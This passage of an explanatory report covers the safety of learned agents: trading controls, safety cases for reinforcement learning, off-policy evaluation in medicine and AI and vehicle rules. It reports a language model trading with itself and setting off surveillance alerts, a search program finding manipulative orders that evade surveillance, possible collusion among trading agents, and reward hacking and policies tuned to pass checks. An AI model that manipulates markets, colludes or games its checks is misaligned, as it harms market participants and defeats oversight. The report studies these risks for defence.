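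Controls can also hinder legitimate trading. Nandi and colleagues tested checks on two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a simulated market. Without the checks, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, which set off surveillance alerts. The checks eliminated the alerts but reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%. Most of the rejected orders broke a limit on the number of prices Sonnet could quote, not the rule against trading with itself.

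The checks had already blocked the only behaviour that was setting off the surveillance, so the lack of alerts did not show that the surveillance worked. In a separate test, a search program found manipulative order patterns that gained from moving the price without setting off the surveillance rules, though such a pattern could still lose money overall. A learned detector caught all of them, but also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's 12-minute sessions, which would mean about five false alarms in a trading day.

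### Rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that limit the risks of their access to the markets. Brokers must review these controls, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

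The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, require firms to test a trading algorithm before using it or substantially changing it. Firms also need pre-trade limits, real-time monitoring, a kill switch and an annual review. A separate regulation bans market manipulation, whether a person or an algorithm carries it out. Britain copied both sets of rules into its own law when it left the EU. The EU and Britain have since been revising their market rules, so some details may have changed.

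These rules apply whether or not an algorithm learns, but learning makes it harder to decide what counts as a substantial change. RBC says in its announcement of Aiden Arrival, published by Finextra, that the agent gains experience "in real-time". If its weights change during trading, tests of an earlier version may no longer apply. Those tests would be more informative if the weights were frozen, though the agent could still adapt through its memory.

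### Failures that stay within every limit

A limit on each firm's trading does little to protect against many firms making the same mistake. Suppose 50 firms each own $10 million of the same stock and their agents all decide to sell at once. Together they would try to sell $500 million without any firm exceeding its limit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may share errors. Nehemya and colleagues' attack also transferred between networks, succeeding at least 93% of the time, probably because the networks processed their data with the same code.

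Kill switches could make such an episode worse if many market makers stopped buying at once. Exchanges can pause trading when a price moves too quickly, which gives people time to respond whatever the cause. To find shared weaknesses in advance, regulators would need to know which firms use similar models and data, and to test those models together.

Collusion is even harder to catch with limits, because the agents may trade less than they would in a competitive market. Laws against collusion usually require some agreement or contact between firms, and there may be no agreement to find. A regulator with access to the agents could put them in a simulator, force one to trade more aggressively, and see whether the others punish it. This could reveal collusion that depends on threats. It would not reveal agents that trade cautiously because of a shared learning error, since they might not react.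 The regulator could find those by training a new agent against the frozen ones and checking whether it earns more by trading aggressively.

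## The safety case and the rules for deployment

A safety case is the argument that a learned agent is safe enough to deploy for a particular use. No test result, proof or operating record shows this by itself, so the safety case explains how the evidence supports the conclusion and which assumptions that support depends on.

### From evidence to a conclusion

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that a car with the braking agent will hit fewer than one in 3,000 pedestrians who step out at least 1.5 seconds ahead of it on a straight urban road. It would have to support at least four smaller claims:

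- The policy rarely fails in the simulator. The 10,000 collision-free trials at each time setting support this.
- The simulator is close enough to the road. Brake tests on the real car and recordings of real pedestrians would help here.
- The sensors measure distance and speed accurately, including at night and in rain.
- Nobody is trying to cause a collision, or the car can withstand anyone who does.

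The published trials support only the first claim. If the manufacturer has no evidence for the fourth, it has to list that claim as an assumption, which a reviewer can accept or reject. Doubts about the separate claims also add up, so a reviewer who is 95% sure of each might be only 80% sure that all four are true.

A safety case is little use if the people preparing it already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

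### Six stages for a learned agent

AMLAS is a University of York method for building safety cases for systems that use supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it into AMLAS-RL, for agents that learn by trial and error. Each stage of AMLAS-RL produces part of the safety argument and its evidence, and if a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

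| Stage | What the team does | What changes from supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the system and its operating domain, and gives the agent its share of the safety requirements | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns that share into requirements engineers can build to | Requirements cover whole runs, so they overlap with those for the complete system |
| 3. Data management | Decides what experience the agent needs | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace fixed datasets |
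| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate policies and picks the best | The development log has to record the reward function and any cost function |
| 5. Verification | A separate team tests the chosen policy | The tests follow the new verification plan and look for signs of reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the agent inside the complete system and logs its errors | The log has to cover sequences of states |

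The third stage changes most. A team training an image classifier can check its photographs before training starts, for example by counting how many show night scenes. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data as it acts, so the team has to plan how the data will be generated, including which simulator to use and where episodes start and end. The AMLAS criteria for a dataset then become criteria for the simulator, which should have accurate physics, cover the operating domain and produce readings that match those of the real sensors. The training plan should also make the agent revisit important states often enough.

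The verification team writes its own plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the agent. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the policy until it passed the planned checks, even if it was still unsafe in other situations.

Logging sequences of states and actions matters because a log of only the last state and action before a collision might show the braking agent braking fully, even though its mistake was braking too gently several steps earlier.

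### A simulated delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out. Eight unsafe zones could damage its cargo, and hitting an obstacle ended the mission. The policy took in 48 sensor readings and set the speed of each wheel. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal, but lost 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision.

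After the developers tested the policy, the verification team ran 500 trials with everything placed at random and 250 with the vehicle starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified finite model of the vehicle's behaviour, then used this model in a program called PRISM to calculate the probabilities of success and collision.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | General trials | Trials near obstacle | Finite model |
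|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general trials but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advised returning to the third stage and did not take this version to deployment.

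Even in the test that passed, the true success rate could easily be below 60%, because a measured rate of 60.8% over 500 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 56.5% to 65.1%. If the measured rate stayed the same, it would take about 14,000 trials for the bottom of the interval to reach 60%. The failure is also inconclusive, since 57.6% of 250 trials is compatible with a true rate above 60%. The general trials do show that the collision requirement was met, because the interval around the 5.4% collision rate ends well below 10%.

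The second requirement limits the vehicle to 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, but the tests report an average. If the vehicle spent 50 timesteps there in a quarter of missions and 4 in the rest, the average would be 15.5, even though a quarter of missions would have exceeded the limit.

The paper also contains the kind of errors that reviewers of a safety case have to catch. Its formulas for the finite model swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. A sign error in the printed reward function would reward collisions. The results suggest that the researchers used the intended formulas and reward function.

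Both teams used the same simulator, Safety Gymnasium, and the example assumes that it models the vehicle perfectly. Having a second team offers little protection if the simulator is wrong or malicious. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, where they would have to support that assumption with evidence.

### Different evidence for different claims

A safety case for a real product would combine several kinds of evidence. Each kind supports a narrow claim, and only while specific conditions stay the same.

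| Evidence | Claim it can support | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | Attackers with this access and this much effort succeeded at this rate | A new attack, easier access or a retrained policy |
| Provenance records | These are the components that the named suppliers released | A changed component or a compromised supplier |
| Proof | The policy or closed loop has this property for every input or starting state in this region | New weights, a larger region or an error in the model |
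| Runtime checks | The filter replaces unsafe actions while its readings and model are accurate | New sensors, weaker brakes or a backup that no longer works |
| Operating data | This version failed at this rate in these conditions | New software, new conditions or the arrival of attackers |

One kind of evidence cannot replace another. For example, a signed file from a trusted supplier may still contain a weak policy.

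If engineers record which claims depend on which components, they only have to redo part of the safety case after an update. If the manufacturer retrains the braking policy, it has to repeat the attack tests and any proofs about the network, because they concerned the old weights. The stopping-distance filter does not depend on the policy, so the argument for it still holds. If the manufacturer instead fits weaker brakes, the weights stay the same but the filter's formula is wrong. A developer who expects to retrain often has good reason to base as much of the case as possible on a filter that rarely changes.

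Even a small update can be unsafe, because retraining on a little new data can change a policy's decisions in other situations. As an easy first check, engineers can give the old and new policies the same recorded observations and compare their actions. They also need closed-loop tests, because replaying recorded observations cannot show what would happen after the new policy acts differently.

An operator may have to reopen a safety case when a new threat appears, even if the product has not changed. KataGo's weights did not change when researchers published the cyclic attack, but no one could still claim that it would withstand a determined opponent. After a similar discovery, the operator of a safety-critical system would have to restrict the system's use until they had repaired it and tested the repair against newly trained attackers.

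Operating data can also disprove one claim in a safety case even when the overall figures are good. If Waymo's safety case for freeway driving included a claim that its cars stay out of closed lanes, the first entries into those lanes in 2026 disproved it, even though nobody was hurt.

### Medicine, where agents cannot experiment freely

AMLAS-RL works best when the agent can fail thousands of times in a good simulator. An agent that learned drug doses by trial and error on patients would harm some of them, and no simulator of a critically ill patient is as reliable as the ones engineers have for braking. Researchers therefore usually train treatment policies on hospital records. Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician (2018) learned from such records to recommend treatment for sepsis. Every four hours, it chose among 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that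 raise blood pressure).

To estimate how patients would do under such a policy, researchers use off-policy evaluation, which predicts one policy's return from decisions that someone else made. A common method is importance sampling, which testers also use to estimate rare crash rates. Each patient's outcome gets the weight

w = product over decisions of π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would give treatment a to a patient in state s, and μ(a | s) is the probability that the doctors would. Suppose doctors gave drug B to 200 of 1,000 similar patients, and 150 of the 200 survived. To evaluate a policy that always gives B, those 200 patients each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and everyone else gets 0. The estimated survival rate is 150 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 75%.

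Over a long treatment, very few patient records remain useful for evaluating a new policy. A decision every four hours for three days makes 18 decisions. If doctors make the new policy's choice 80% of the time, they make it all 18 times for only 1.8% of patients, or 180 out of 10,000. At 60% agreement, about one patient in 10,000 is left. A large database can therefore contain almost no evidence about the new policy, and the estimate may depend on a few patients.

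More records would reduce that error, but they would not fix confounding, which occurs when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose drugs A and B work equally well. Half of the patients are sicker than their records show, and 60% of them survive, compared with 90% of the others. Doctors can tell who is sicker at the bedside, and give B to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others. Then

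survival with A = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%
survival with B = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%

The true figure is 75% for either drug. An agent trained on these records would learn to avoid B, and off-policy evaluation on the same records would wrongly indicate that avoiding B saves lives.

Researchers can also train a model of how patients respond and test the policy on that. This avoids the long product of probabilities, but any errors in the model carry over to the result. "Doubly robust" methods combine the model with the weights, so the result can still be accurate if one of them is wrong, but they can't correct for a cause that wasn't recorded either. None of these methods provides direct evidence about a treatment that doctors never gave to similar patients. As with backtests, the policy that scores best out of many is likely to be overrated.

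A good off-policy result can justify a trial but is weak grounds for letting an agent treat patients. A hospital could first run the policy and record its recommendations without showing them to anyone. This would show absurd doses and missing data, but not whether the advice helps.

A randomised trial answers that question because it assigns patients at random to be treated with or without the policy's advice, so the two groups differ in hidden severity only by luck. The trial may have to be large, since detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000 patients in each group, at the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. If doctors ignored the advice half the time and this halved the benefit, the trial would need roughly four times as many patients. It would also measure the effect of the policy together with the doctors using it, which a hospital needs to know but which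 is less informative about the policy alone.

Trials can improve off-policy evaluation too. In a sequential trial, researchers randomly assign each patient one of the treatments they consider acceptable at every major decision. They then know μ exactly, and hidden severity cannot influence the choice of treatment. Long sequences of decisions are still a problem, so these trials suit treatments with a few decisions better than hourly dosing.

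The trial's evidence applies only to the version tested, and repeating a trial of 12,000 patients after every update is impractical. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices submit a plan describing the changes they intend to make to an AI system and how they will validate those changes. They can then make the changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

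### What the standards cover

Engineers can follow several standards when they build a safety case. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. Most failures that happen without an attacker are of this kind. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product. It lists topics the case must address and requires the developer to track indicators that would show if a claim had stopped being true, but it does not set an acceptable crash rate.

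ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of safety. It covers machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

European aviation guidance is more specific. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025, but these cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper on AI, which addresses reinforcement learning by name and also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on August 12, and the paper is guidance, so aircraft makers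 cannot yet rely on it as an established route to approval.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions regulators could ask an applicant. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and whether the human's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
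|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published | Covered only as part of the vehicle's behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, marked for revision | Covered only as part of machine learning |
| UL 4600 | Published | Covered only as part of the whole product |
| EASA's proposed rules | Proposed in November 2025 | Left for later |
| EASA's Concept Paper, third issue | Proposed in June 2026 | Addressed by name |

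### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Developers must take suitable measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These threats closely match the attacks on reinforcement learning agents. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs feed back into its training. The article does not mention reinforcement learning, but one of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs) does, in describing how developers train general-purpose models.

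These duties are not yet in force because an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

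Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to many agents that drive, trade or defend networks. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, and the European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's 2025 proposal is an early result. Securities trading is not on the list of high-risk uses, though financial rules already cover trading algorithms. According to a recital, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure, the category that would otherwise be most likely to cover a network defender.

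The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but not after changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment.

### Approval of automated vehicles

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules make the safety case central to approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that they set no single performance threshold. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

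The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than Waymo's comparison with drivers in general, but there is no known crash rate for careful drivers, so regulators will have to judge how each manufacturer interprets it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria and that auditors must examine the company's safety management. Both requirements address assumptions that the delivery-vehicle example left untested.

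Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes rules that assume a car's software does not learn on the road in ways that change its driving. A manufacturer could still train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, freeze it and install it, then treat later versions as software updates. Manufacturers must also report collisions, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operating domain, and submit safety data every year. Incidents like Waymo's entries into closed lanes might therefore become reportable even without a crash, if closed lanes were outside the approved domain.

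The rules have two versions. The first, UN Regulation 185, is for places where a regulator must approve a vehicle before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. It is not yet in force, but will take effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of July 30, 2026, according to the United Nations treaty notice (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027. Countries that apply it will recognise one another's approvals.

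The European Union already approves fully automated vehicles under its own rules, but only 1,500 vehicles of each type can be registered per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows European law. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's would take almost three years to register as a single type. A 2026 EU amendment adds requirements for automated valet parking.

The second version is a technical template for countries including the United States, Canada and China, which each decide whether to make it law. America's road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft in January. As of May, the country had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). NHTSA can still order recalls, and states can withdraw permission to drive, as California did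 with Waymo on its freeways.
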